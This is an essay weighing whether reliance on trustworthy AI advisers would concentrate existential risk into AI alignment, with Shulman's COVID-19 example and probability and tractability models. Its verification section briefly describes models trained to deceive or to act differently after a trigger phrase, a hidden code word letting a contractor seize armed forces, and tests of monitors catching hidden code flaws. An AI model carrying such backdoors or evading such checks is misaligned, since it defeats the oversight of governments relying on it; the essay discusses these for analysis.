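# Whether concentrating existential risk into AI alignment makes it more tractable

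## How existential risk could come to rest on the trustworthiness of AI

An existential risk is the chance of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Standard examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its designers or users intend. "AI alignment" also refers to the research that tries to make AI systems do this.

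A misaligned AI system could itself cause an existential catastrophe, but an aligned and capable one might help people avoid other catastrophes, for example by giving governments advice good enough to keep them out of wars. Most of the remaining existential risk would then depend on whether the AI was trustworthy. Some regard that as progress, since humanity would face one problem instead of many. Others object that this problem is unsolved and that everything would depend on it.

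### Kinds of existential risk

Extinction is the obvious existential catastrophe, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, does not simply equate the two. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. Some existential catastrophes also leave survivors. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse so thorough that people live as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and that nobody can escape.

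Some of these dangers build up with time and some do not. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are the usual example. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A danger with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of striking each year has about a 9.5 per cent chance of striking within a century. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and it does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

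The difference matters for policy because there is always a reason to end a state risk quickly, whereas a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The EA Forum entry names AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk and treats natural dangers as mostly state risks. But some man-made dangers are also state risks. The risk of nuclear war, for example, accumulates every year that hostile states keep their arsenals.

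Ord told Fitch that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom since the atomic bomb, and that the present era is probably the most dangerous humanity will ever go through. The more general claim, known as the "time of perils" hypothesis, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad has disputed this hypothesis.

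### Why alignment is not enough for trust

Here, a trustworthy AI adviser means an AI system whose advice is competent and honest, and which people have good grounds to believe is both. Alignment does not guarantee this. A system could pursue exactly the aim its users gave it, such as keeping an epidemic small, and still forecast the epidemic badly. Or its forecasts could be excellent and honest, but if nobody outside the company that built it could check them, a foreign government would be reasonable to ignore them.

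People may also ignore advice that they have good reason to follow. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. Earlier research reviewed in the study found that the two don't always match. People sometimes accept AI advice despite reservations about the system, and they may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. This reluctance could limit AI's ability to prevent wars, because judging a rival government's intentions is highly subjective.

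People can follow bad advice too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which accurate AI advice improved participants' performance, while faulty advice made them less accurate than people who worked without AI. Consulting the system also made participants more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. The effect may be weaker for a head of government, who has staff and rival agencies to catch mistakes. Still, the experiment illustrates the larger problem on a small scale. Whether people who rely on an adviser do better or worse than they would alone depends on the quality of the adviser, and their own confidence is a poor guide to which is happening.

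### Carl Shulman's pandemic example

The researcher Carl Shulman uses COVID-19 to explain how advice could lower a risk that has nothing to do with AI. He does so in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an interview published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The account of what went wrong in the pandemic is Shulman's own.

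Before COVID-19, specialists already knew that large pandemics recur and that a coronavirus might well cause the next one. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion. If a loss of that size has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the expected cost is $100 billion a year, which is about the top of the range that Shulman thinks is worth spending annually on prevention. That money could have bought global surveillance networks and flexible sensors, which could have helped hospitals in Wuhan identify the new pathogen sooner after the first patients came in.

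Shulman told Wiblin that local officials may have tried to keep news of the outbreak from travelling up the chain too quickly, because a panic could have hurt their careers. With AI systems, the central government could make sense of patchy local reports and forecast how much an uncontained outbreak would harm the country and the leadership. Local officials could consult an AI adviser that recommended the sensible course for the country as a whole, and following its recommendation would protect them if things later went badly. Shulman gives this protection considerable weight because he thinks bureaucrats tend to do whatever is least likely to get them blamed.

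With an early warning, governments could have stopped outgoing flights and traced contacts, and AI systems could have judged whether a tracing effort was sufficient and what it lacked. In the United States the obstacle was testing. By Shulman's account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, botched and delayed its own test and meanwhile prevented anyone else from testing. A president with an adviser he trusted would have had a forecast of how the pandemic would develop and affect his chances of re-election, which would have given him a motive to overrule the agency.

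Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks that at least ten times as much additional money would have been well spent. European governments haggled over prices and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". This was again partly due to fear of blame, because a politician who pays for a vaccine before the trials are over looks foolish if it fails. Shulman imagines a public AI adviser, nicknamed HonestGPT, whose estimates everyone can look up. A politician who followed the estimates could cite them, and one who went against them would look worse to voters if the decision turned out badly. The adviser could also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, and listed beforehand the regulatory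 delays that would get in the way.

COVID-19 did not threaten humanity's survival, but Shulman made a further claim to Wiblin that bears on existential risk. He said that advice of this kind would lead societies to change until they could withstand even an engineered pandemic. He gives much less detail here, and a person designing a pathogen can adapt to defences in a way that the coronavirus of 2020 could not. Still, the pattern from COVID-19 applies to existential risk too. At several points in the pandemic, somebody already knew the better course, but the people with the power to take it did not know whom to believe or feared the consequences for themselves.

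The tools for preventing war would differ. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests forecasting systems that model the effects of policies, and negotiation tools that might quickly simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and test a vast number of agreements before proposing one. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century, because such wars make other dangers worse.

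### Whether anyone would listen

Rob Wiblin put to Shulman the sceptic's case that politics is about power as well as understanding the issues. For example, the Democrats running against Donald Trump in 2020 might have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answered that people in power mostly want results, since leaders who fail may lose their positions. They could use AI systems that their allies had built or audited, and they would not have to convince the whole country before changing their own conduct. AI would also make up for the shortage of trusted expert staff, which often stops a leader's decisions from taking effect further down.

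Shulman thinks an opposition gains from sabotage only while voters blame the wrong people for the damage. He would expect an enormous political effect if 5 per cent of voters asked an AI system which party would leave them better off and voted accordingly. This is a fair reply on pandemics, because almost everyone gains when they end quickly. It is less reassuring about a ruler who wants a war and would ask an AI system how to win it.

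Shulman himself is unsure how much demand there will be for honest advice, since people like news that flatters their side. If a ruling clergy saw that some AI systems weakened believers' faith and others strengthened it, it might soon require both the public and its own members to use the second kind. Overall, he expects AI to make public knowledge either much better or much worse than it is now, and his best guess is much better.

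Verification is a harder problem, which Shulman himself raised in the conversation with Wiblin. He asked of the people who might benefit from AI advice, "how can they know they can trust that advice in high-stakes situations?" Suppose a legislator asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and the answer favours OpenAI. The answer might be correct, but the legislator has no way to tell. Shulman said the ability of different parties to establish that an AI system is honest could be an "absolutely critical linchpin".

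Shulman proposes that rivals do the checking separately. Left and right, or America and China, would each train a model to predict accurately, or audit an existing one, and would use interpretability techniques, which examine the concepts inside a neural network, to find out what the model represents as true. If models from hostile camps gave the same answers, an outsider who understood none of the technical work would still have evidence that the answers were sound. He compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about the age of the dinosaurs. Researchers could also test their rules for good reasoning by training an AI system to deceive while obeying them, and then seeing whether the deception went undetected. Shulman cites an early experiment of roughly this kind by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had the language model GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws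 and tested procedures for catching them. The procedures helped somewhat but were far from perfect.

Shulman does not claim the remedy would be ready in time. A security agency cannot find every hidden weakness in a commercial product such as Windows, and a developer can train an AI model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase, then act very differently. In a technologically mature world, every country could train its own adviser from textbook knowledge. But in the early years, when governments would most need advice about AI itself, one company or state may be well ahead, the others will lack the skill to inspect its system, and the leader may be unwilling to hand over the software that gives it its bargaining power.

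### The case for concentration and the case against

If societies get past all this and come to rely on AI advice for their protection, wars and pandemics would become less likely. The remaining danger would largely be that the advice is incompetent or dishonest, or that the systems giving it turn against the people who depend on them. This is a relocation of risk, meaning a change that lowers several existential risks by making the outcome depend on something else, in this case the trustworthiness of AI. The argument for welcoming it has three premises.

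1. Trustworthy AI would remove most of the existential risk that comes from other sources.
2. The existential risk that AI adds is smaller than the risk it removes.
3. Effort on one problem achieves more than the same effort spread over many.

These premises imply that concentrating existential risk in AI alignment makes it more tractable, meaning that a given proportional increase in effort would solve a larger share of it. Premises 1 and 2 are about how much risk there is, and premise 3 is about how readily work reduces it. Someone who accepted only premises 1 and 2 could conclude that the world would be safer, but would have no reason yet to think that the remaining risk was easier to reduce.

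The opposing argument uses the engineering concept of a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone brings down the whole system.

1. If societies rely on AI for protection against many catastrophes, one failure of its trustworthiness exposes them to all of those catastrophes together.
2. People already manage the separate risks in part, with safeguards that seldom all fail at once, while nobody has solved alignment or found a dependable way to verify it.
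3. Effort on one unsolved problem achieves less than the same effort spread over risks that people already know how to reduce.

The conclusion is that concentration makes existential risk less tractable, even if it shortens the list of dangers.

Some of the material for this objection comes from Shulman, who is hopeful about AI advisers. He warned Wiblin that the instruments of the state may come to depend on the loyalties of AI systems, and that a contractor who had hidden a code word in them could in principle take over a country's armed forces, a far greater reward than a secret flaw in a Boeing aircraft would offer. Ord's remarks to Fitch bear on premise 2. He said that people who work on alignment have found it much more difficult than one might have thought, and that societies usually learn to handle dangers by making mistakes and studying them, which they cannot do with an existential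 catastrophe.

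## How many separate risks compare with one large risk

The arguments for and against concentrating existential risk in AI both compare many separate risks with one large one. It helps to know which is more dangerous before asking which is easier to reduce.

Suppose that humanity faces several existential risks this century, with probabilities r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, and that they are independent, meaning that whether one strikes has no bearing on whether another does. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

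1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

Ten risks of 2.2% each give a total risk of about 20%. This is slightly less than their sum of 22%, because adding them double-counts the cases in which two catastrophes would strike. A world with these ten risks is about as likely to end in catastrophe as a world with one risk of 20%.

### Why separate risks are not like separate safeguards

If humanity faces ten existential risks, failing to prevent any one of them is enough for catastrophe. Ten small risks can still seem safer than one large one because spreading things out is usually prudent. Ten safeguards against a flood, for example, are safer than one because the water gets through only if all ten fail.

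Investments are a misleading comparison too. An investor who divides her savings equally among ten companies, each with an independent 2.2% chance of going bankrupt, also has about a 20% chance of seeing at least one bankruptcy. But she would probably lose only a tenth of her money. Her position would resemble humanity's if the first bankruptcy wiped out her other nine holdings.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a paper that discusses pandemics, similarly argues that naive cost-benefit analysis fails in Russian roulette because a player who loses cannot keep playing. The paper also treats any trade-off analysis under existential risk as an error, which seems too strong here. Someone who must choose which of two existential risks to reduce can compare the chance of survival under each choice, without weighing survival against money.

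The total risk also depends on whether the separate risks are independent. The chance that at least one of two catastrophes strikes is r₁ + r₂ minus the chance that both would. Two independent risks of 10% give a total of 19%, but the total would be 10% if they always struck together and 20% if they never did. So as long as each risk keeps its size, a tendency to strike together (positive correlation) makes survival more likely, because it leaves more of the probability for futures with no catastrophe. For the ten risks of 2.2%, the total could be as low as 2.2% or as high as 22%. Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards, which protect people less if they tend to fail together.

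### The value of removing one risk

Let Q be the chance of surviving every risk except the first. Humanity's chance of survival is (1 − r₁)Q with the first risk and Q without it, so removing that risk raises the chance of survival by r₁Q. The value of removing a risk is therefore its size multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others.

If two independent risks are 90% and 10%, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, so the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90%, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10%. The larger risk is nine times the size of the smaller, but removing it reduces the total 81 times as much, because most of the people saved from the smaller risk would later die from the larger one. Once the larger risk is gone, though, removing the smaller one lowers the total by ten points instead of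 one.

Partial reductions work the same way. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) imagine two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the overall chance of survival is then 3.6% rather than 3.2%. They also derive a rule for splitting a budget, assuming that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount. The rule is to divide the current chance of surviving each risk by the increase per dollar, and to give more money to the risks with lower results.

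Elga and colleagues then gave problems of this kind to 2,072 members of the public, who each divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants sensibly put more money where it bought a larger reduction in risk, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Neither restating the problems in terms of survival nor telling participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each risk made a difference. Policymakers might do better, and real spending usually has diminishing returns, which is a reason to spread it more than the model recommends. Still, the experiments give some reason to distrust the feeling that effort on existential risk should be spread across many risks.

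The size of the other risks matters much less when every risk is small. In a discussion of the paper on the EA Forum, Elga gave the example of two risks, one that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and another that it has a 99% chance of surviving. Slightly raising the chance of surviving the first is worth 10% more than raising the chance of surviving the second by the same amount. If the first chance were 80%, raising it would be worth about 24% more. He agreed with a commenter that the effect is very small when every risk is close to zero, and pointed out that Ord also notes this in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

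The effect is modest by Ord's estimates. He puts total existential risk over the next 100 years at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, according to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the others together come to about 7.4%. Removing the AI risk would then lower the total by 9.3 percentage points, and removing all the others would lower it by 6.7. The decimals only illustrate the method, since Ord warns in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that his numbers are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

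### Catastrophes that people survive

Economists have studied a related problem and reached a seemingly opposite result. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask how much consumption a society should give up to avert disasters such as nuclear terrorism or a very large epidemic. The disasters they model destroy a fraction of consumption and can happen repeatedly, but society survives them.

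In one example, each of two disasters will halve consumption at a future date unless someone averts it. If only one disaster were coming, society would be willing to give up 33% of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If both were coming, society would be willing to give up 40% to avert just one of them. The second disaster therefore makes averting the first more valuable, which is the opposite of what happens with two existential risks.

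The two results are consistent. A survivable disaster leaves people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from losing a given amount. This effect outweighs their having less to lose only if people are sufficiently risk-averse (in the model, if the coefficient of relative risk aversion exceeds 1). The model has little direct bearing on extinction, because nobody would be left to suffer further losses, but it does apply to disasters on the scale of COVID-19, which an AI adviser might also help to prevent.

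Martin and Pindyck also find that a society may be right to avert only one of two disasters, even if each would be worth averting on its own. In the same example, society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either disaster alone, but only 60% to avert both. If averting each one costs 35%, averting both is better than averting neither, but averting one is best, because people who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel the next sacrifice more.

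This gives some support to the case for concentration, because paying once for trustworthy AI advice might protect against several disasters. In the example, a measure that averted both disasters for a single payment of 35% would be far better than any of the other options. But nobody knows whether trustworthy AI would be such good value.

### Risks of unknown size

So far, every risk has had a known size. Suppose instead that a risk is equally likely to be 0% or 40% per period, and that it stays at that level permanently. Its average is 20%, but over several periods it differs greatly from a risk known to be 20%.

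| Periods | Chance of surviving a known 20% risk | Chance of surviving a risk of either 0% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

With the known risk, the chance of survival shrinks by a fifth every period. With the uncertain risk, there is a 50% chance that the world is safe and stays safe. In the dangerous world, the chance of surviving ten periods is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the overall chance of survival is roughly 50%. Uncertainty helps for the same reason correlation did. The catastrophes are concentrated in the dangerous world, where any after the first make no difference to survival.

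Survival is also evidence against living in the dangerous world, so people who get through the first period should lower their probability of living there from 50% to 37.5%. Their risk in the second period is then 15%, and by the tenth period it falls to 0.4%.

The uncertain risk is still terrible, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. If the world is the dangerous one, the risk remains 40% in every period, however confident the survivors become. It would be much better to find out which world it is before the first period begins.

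The advantage also disappears if the risk does not stay fixed. Suppose that every new generation of AI systems had its own 50% chance of being safe, independent of earlier generations. The chance of surviving ten generations would again be 11%. There is also no advantage in a transition that humanity makes only once, because over a single period an uncertain risk averaging 20% is exactly as bad as a known risk of 20%. If the arrival of advanced AI is such a transition, uncertainty about how hard alignment is does not improve the odds of surviving it.

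Ignorance about the sizes of many separate risks can also make people too pessimistic. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers a number of independent threats and starts by treating every fraction of civilisations that might survive each one, from none to all, as equally likely. By the paper's formula, the chance that more than half of civilisations survive everything is 50% with one threat, about 15% with two and about 3% with three. But someone who lists pandemics as one threat will get a more hopeful answer than someone who lists natural and engineered pandemics separately, although neither knows more than the other. If people estimate risks this way, ten separate dangers will look much worse than a single danger called "AI" just because the list is longer.

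### Great-power war and other shared causes

Existential risks are not really independent. A war between great powers, for example, could lead within a few years to a nuclear exchange, new biological weapons and the hurried use of poorly tested AI systems. Ord calls such dangers risk factors, which Fitch describes as things that won't end humanity themselves but could make it much more susceptible to threats that would.

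Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a great-power war this century, and that each of ten existential risks is 1% without a war and 5% with one. Each risk then averages 2.2%, as in the first example. The total risk is 18.7%, slightly below the 20% for independent risks, because the risks tend to occur together.

This is not reassuring, because the chance of war is what makes the risks so large. Preventing the war would lower the total by about nine points, to 9.6%, while removing one of the ten risks would lower it by only 1.6 points. The war therefore accounts for about half of the total, much more than Ord's guess of a tenth. But in any case of this kind, someone who only looked for the biggest of the ten risks would miss the best option, which is preventing the war.

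*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* makes roughly this complaint about research on existential risk, including *The Precipice*. It objects that researchers treat the dangers as almost independent and give each its own field. The complaint matters little for the total in the example, where assuming independence changes the answer by little more than a percentage point. It matters much more for setting priorities. It would also matter for the total if the estimates of each risk had left out war, because the total would then come to 9.6%, about half the right figure.

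A list of separate risks would miss some dangers that arise only when several problems combine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes disturbances that a society could manage one at a time but that do more damage when they coincide and weaken its ability to respond. For example, a society might survive an epidemic, a financial collapse or a long power cut on its own, but all three together could be disastrous. The paper adds that anyone who calls such a combination an existential risk must still explain how the damage would become permanent.

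If risks share causes, it makes sense to compare ways to reduce them as well as the risks themselves. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a LessWrong forum post, reaches this conclusion after presenting a simple model for dividing effort. The post states that the model leaves out measures that lower several risks at once. Preventing great-power war is one such measure, and trustworthy AI advice might be another.

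### What remains of the worry about a single point of failure

If ten existential risks add up to a total of 20%, and reliance on AI replaced them with a single risk of 20%, humanity would be no more likely to suffer an existential catastrophe. Engineers try to avoid single points of failure partly because losing a whole system is worse than losing a piece of it, but any existential catastrophe already means losing everything. One failure of AI would expose societies to many catastrophes at once, which matters little if each of them is existential, because the first would be enough. It matters more for survivable disasters, which do more harm in combination.

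The objection therefore has to be that the single risk would be larger than the risks it replaced, or harder to reduce. Let *a* be the present existential risk from AI and *b* the background risk, meaning the combined existential risk from all other sources. If reliance on AI removed the whole background risk, the formula for removing a risk implies that humanity would be safer as long as the risk from AI rose by less than *b*(1 − *a*). On Ord's estimates, the risk from AI could rise from 10% to almost 16.7% and humanity would still be safer. But if the risk from AI is already 90% and the background risk is 10%, the risk from AI could rise only to 91%. So people who are very pessimistic about alignment have little to gain from AI's help with other dangers, and good reason to oppose anything that makes AI even slightly riskier. People who think alignment will probably go well can accept a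 larger increase.

Ord has a reason to view AI somewhat more favourably than its effect on total risk alone would suggest. He points out that some risks are more likely to arise in worlds with high potential (EA Forum, *Total existential risk*). AI adds to existential risk but could also help humanity realise its potential, so two worlds with the same total risk may not have equally good prospects.

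Alternatively, one large risk may be harder to reduce than many small ones. Multiplying the probabilities does almost nothing to settle this. Removing one of ten 2.2% risks lowers the total by 1.8 percentage points, and cutting a single 20% risk by a tenth lowers it by 2 percentage points. The better use of effort depends almost entirely on how much work each would take.

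## What makes a problem tractable, and when merging problems helps

The third premise in the case for concentration is about tractability, the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. The term comes from people who advise donors and job-seekers on which of the world's problems to work on. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors, which amount to:

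The good done per extra dollar equals (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra dollar). These three factors are the problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other terms cancel. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million doubles the funding of a field that had $1 million, but adds only a thousandth to that of a field that had $1 billion.

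80,000 Hours calls tractability "solvability" and estimates it as the fraction of the remaining problem that would be solved by doubling the effort aimed directly at it. It adopted this measure in 2017 to replace a qualitative score. Doubling the effort might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% if progress is easy, but solve only another 1% if progress is slow. A 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as reducing it by 10% for certain.

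### What tractability leaves out

A large problem need not be tractable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and which few institutes are trying to prevent. Many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, which is a major reason not to work on it now.

Tractability also differs from the difficulty of a full solution and from the lowest achievable risk. Suppose two existential risks each stand at 20%. Doubling the effort on the first would cut it to 10%, but no amount of effort could bring it below 9%. Doubling the effort on the second would cut it only to 19%, but a hundredfold increase in effort would eliminate it. The first risk is more tractable today, although only the second has a full solution.

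In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum post about back-of-the-envelope estimates of this kind, Lizka (2025) warns that people often overlook such lower limits. In her example, rogue AI agents could make the Earth uninhabitable, and she thinks no amount of investment in technical alignment research could reduce that risk to about zero. If she is right, years of quick progress on alignment could still leave a substantial risk.

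Concentrating risk in AI mainly affects alignment's importance. If trustworthy AI would also prevent wars and pandemics, solving alignment does more good, and so does each dollar spent on it. But suppose doubling alignment research would reduce the chance that AI proves untrustworthy by a tenth. The reduction would be the same if more came to depend on AI. The third premise therefore needs its own support.

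### Logarithmic returns

How much a given effort achieves depends on how much people have already done. People usually assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a theoretical reason to expect this in fields that contain many different problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that the harder ones are no more valuable on average. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. If people start with the easiest, the first group takes 10 units, the second 100 and the third 1,000, but each group brings roughly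 the same benefit.

The result doesn't depend much on the order in which people tackle the problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, people worked on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of effort was about a quarter as useful after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

Some evidence supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict, though he acknowledges there may be other reasons. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root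 in new ones, where quadrupling the total would double the number of first-rate contributors. Alignment is a young field, so extra effort there may run into diminishing returns more slowly than the logarithmic model implies. But, as Cotton-Barratt notes, counting first-rate contributors is a doubtful way to measure progress.

The theory also assumes that no single discovery is much more valuable than all the others. That may not be true of alignment if most of the benefit depends on one breakthrough.

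### Problems of unknown difficulty

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) sets out a separate model for cases like that. In this model, effort achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. People do not know where the threshold is, even to the nearest power of ten.

The simplest version spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest plausible difficulty *y*. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then

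ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose a problem's difficulty is between 1 and 10,000 units, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of success is then 25% within 10 units, 50% within 100 and 75% within 1,000. Returns are again logarithmic, this time because people don't know how difficult the problem is. If they have spent *z* units without success and the maximum difficulty is *y*, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is about 1 ÷ (*z* ln(*y*/*z*)). In this example, that is about 1.4% after 10 units and 0.2% after 100.

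In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt used the model to estimate tractability. If the chance of success is *p* by the time total effort grows from *z* to *y*, tractability is roughly *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*). A 50% chance of success within a thousandfold increase in effort gives about 0.07, and the same chance within a hundredfold increase gives about 0.11. A tenfold error in the required effort therefore changes the estimate by only about half. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness when people choose what to work on. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for problems nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

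The model works badly if people know something about the structure of the problem. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine against it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have been almost useless, because manufacturing and distributing billions of doses was bound to cost far more. Cotton-Barratt also describes the opposite case, in which a slow method is sure to work and the only question is whether a faster one exists. The chance of success then jumps when people have spent enough to finish the slow method.

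Alignment fits the model imperfectly in other ways. The model covers problems that need solving only once, but each new generation of AI systems might need fresh work. Partial progress might also be worth something, since an imperfect safeguard can still lower the risk. And people can learn from their lack of success only if they would have recognised success, which is uncertain because solutions to alignment are so hard to verify.

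### How broad definitions mislead

Lizka discusses a popular rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of at most 100. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable than usual needs ten doublings of effort, or about a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling normally brings. Few solvable problems seem to need that much. A single doubling would nearly solve a problem ten times more tractable than usual, and such opportunities are rare.

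She shows how someone could abuse this rule. A charity that wants to vaccinate 100 people could redefine its goal to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom it has almost no way of reaching. The importance of the goal would rise about a thousandfold, while under the rule of thumb its tractability would fall by at most a factor of 100. The charity would then look at least ten times more worthwhile, although its money would still go to the same 100 people.

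The case for concentration could go wrong in the same way. If "alignment" comes to mean safety from AI, war and pandemics together, its importance rises, and anyone applying the rule would wrongly conclude that its tractability has not fallen much. A related mistake is to credit alignment with preventing wars and pandemics but count only the work of alignment researchers, leaving out the diplomats and epidemiologists who also work on those dangers.

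Still, Lizka accepts that adopting a broader problem sometimes makes sense, if people can make faster progress on the whole that way than by working on any of its parts. AI advice that actually prevented wars and pandemics would be an example.

### Ten small risks or one large one

The earlier example of ten independent 2.2% risks, which total about 20%, can show how much easier the merged problem would have to be. If one unit of effort goes to each risk and halves it to 1.1%, the total falls to about 10.5%. In the merged case, all ten units go to a single 20% risk.

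Counting how many times a risk has been halved is a convenient way to measure progress. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a model in which the chance that a disaster causes extinction is the product of several probabilities, including the chance that it starts and the chance that it then scales up. Halving any one of them halves the whole risk, whatever the others are.

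If one unit still halves the merged risk, ten units halve it ten times and 0.02% remains. If halving it takes ten units, 10% remains, about the same as with separate risks. If halving it takes thirty, about 16% remains. Merging therefore helps only if halving the merged risk takes less than about ten times as many units as halving one of the small risks.

This calculation's assumption that every halving takes the same effort favours merging. Logarithmic returns suggest that later halvings are harder. Cotton-Barratt links these returns to the experience curve, a manufacturing pattern in which each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. If risk behaved similarly, the second halving would take twice as much extra effort as the first, and the third would take four times as much.

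| Cost of the first halving | Remaining risk if later halvings cost the same | Remaining risk if each halving costs twice as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 10 units | 10% | 10% |
| 30 units | 16% | 15% |

The break-even point is still about ten, because ten units of effort then halve the risk exactly once. But if the merged problem turns out to be easy, the gain is smaller than before. Effort may also be unable to reduce the risk below some limit. If that limit were 11%, merging would be worse than keeping the risks separate, however little effort the first halving took.

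Nobody knows how many units a halving would take. Suppose that it is equally likely to take 1 or 19. If later halvings take as much as the first, merging leaves a risk of 0.02% in the easy case and 13.9% in the hard case. The average is about 7%, well below the 10.5% that remains with separate risks. As the title of the forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* suggests, a single best guess about difficulty can mislead. Here, using only the average of 10 units might make merging seem to make no difference, because it overlooks the several more halvings that are possible if the problem is easy.

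### If no effort works

Some problems may have no feasible solution. Suppose the merged risk is 20%, and there is a 30% chance that nothing people could do would reduce it. If they could otherwise reduce it almost to zero, the expected remaining risk is about 30% of 20%, or 6%.

If the ten risks stay separate, each has its own independent 30% chance of being impossible to reduce, and people can almost eliminate those that are reducible. Each risk then averages 0.66%, and together they come to about 6.4%. So the expected risk is about 6% whether the risks are merged or separate. Both figures assume people have plenty of resources. If they have only ten units, and halving the merged risk takes all ten, about 13% remains in both cases.

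The difference is in the spread of outcomes. The merged risk ends up at either 20% or almost zero. Of the ten separate risks, an average of three are impossible to reduce. The chance that none are is less than 3%, and the chance that all ten are is about six in a million. There is a more than 90% chance that the remaining total is between 2.2% and 10.5%.

Worry about staking everything on one problem is justified if that problem is more likely to be hopeless than the separate ones. A wider spread of possible outcomes makes no difference by itself to a danger that humanity faces only once. With a 50% chance that nothing works on the merged risk and a 10% chance for each separate risk, the expected remaining risk would be 10% for the merged risk and only about 2% for the separate ones. People who think alignment is unusually likely to be hopeless therefore have a good reason to resist concentration.

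The spread could also matter if people found out in time which problems were hopeless. They could then move their effort to problems where it would help, provided the risks were separate. If the risks had been merged, people would learn that relying on AI had been a mistake, which would help only if they could still go back to managing the risks separately.

### What could make merging cheap or expensive

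The best reason to expect merging problems to save work is that knowledge is reusable. As Cotton-Barratt puts it, a question can be Herculean to answer the first time and trivial the second. A reliable test of whether an AI system is honest would be useful for advice about both missiles and viruses. By contrast, a better vaccine doesn't help verify an arms treaty. If the same discovery would protect against all ten risks, protecting against all of them might take little more work than protecting against one.

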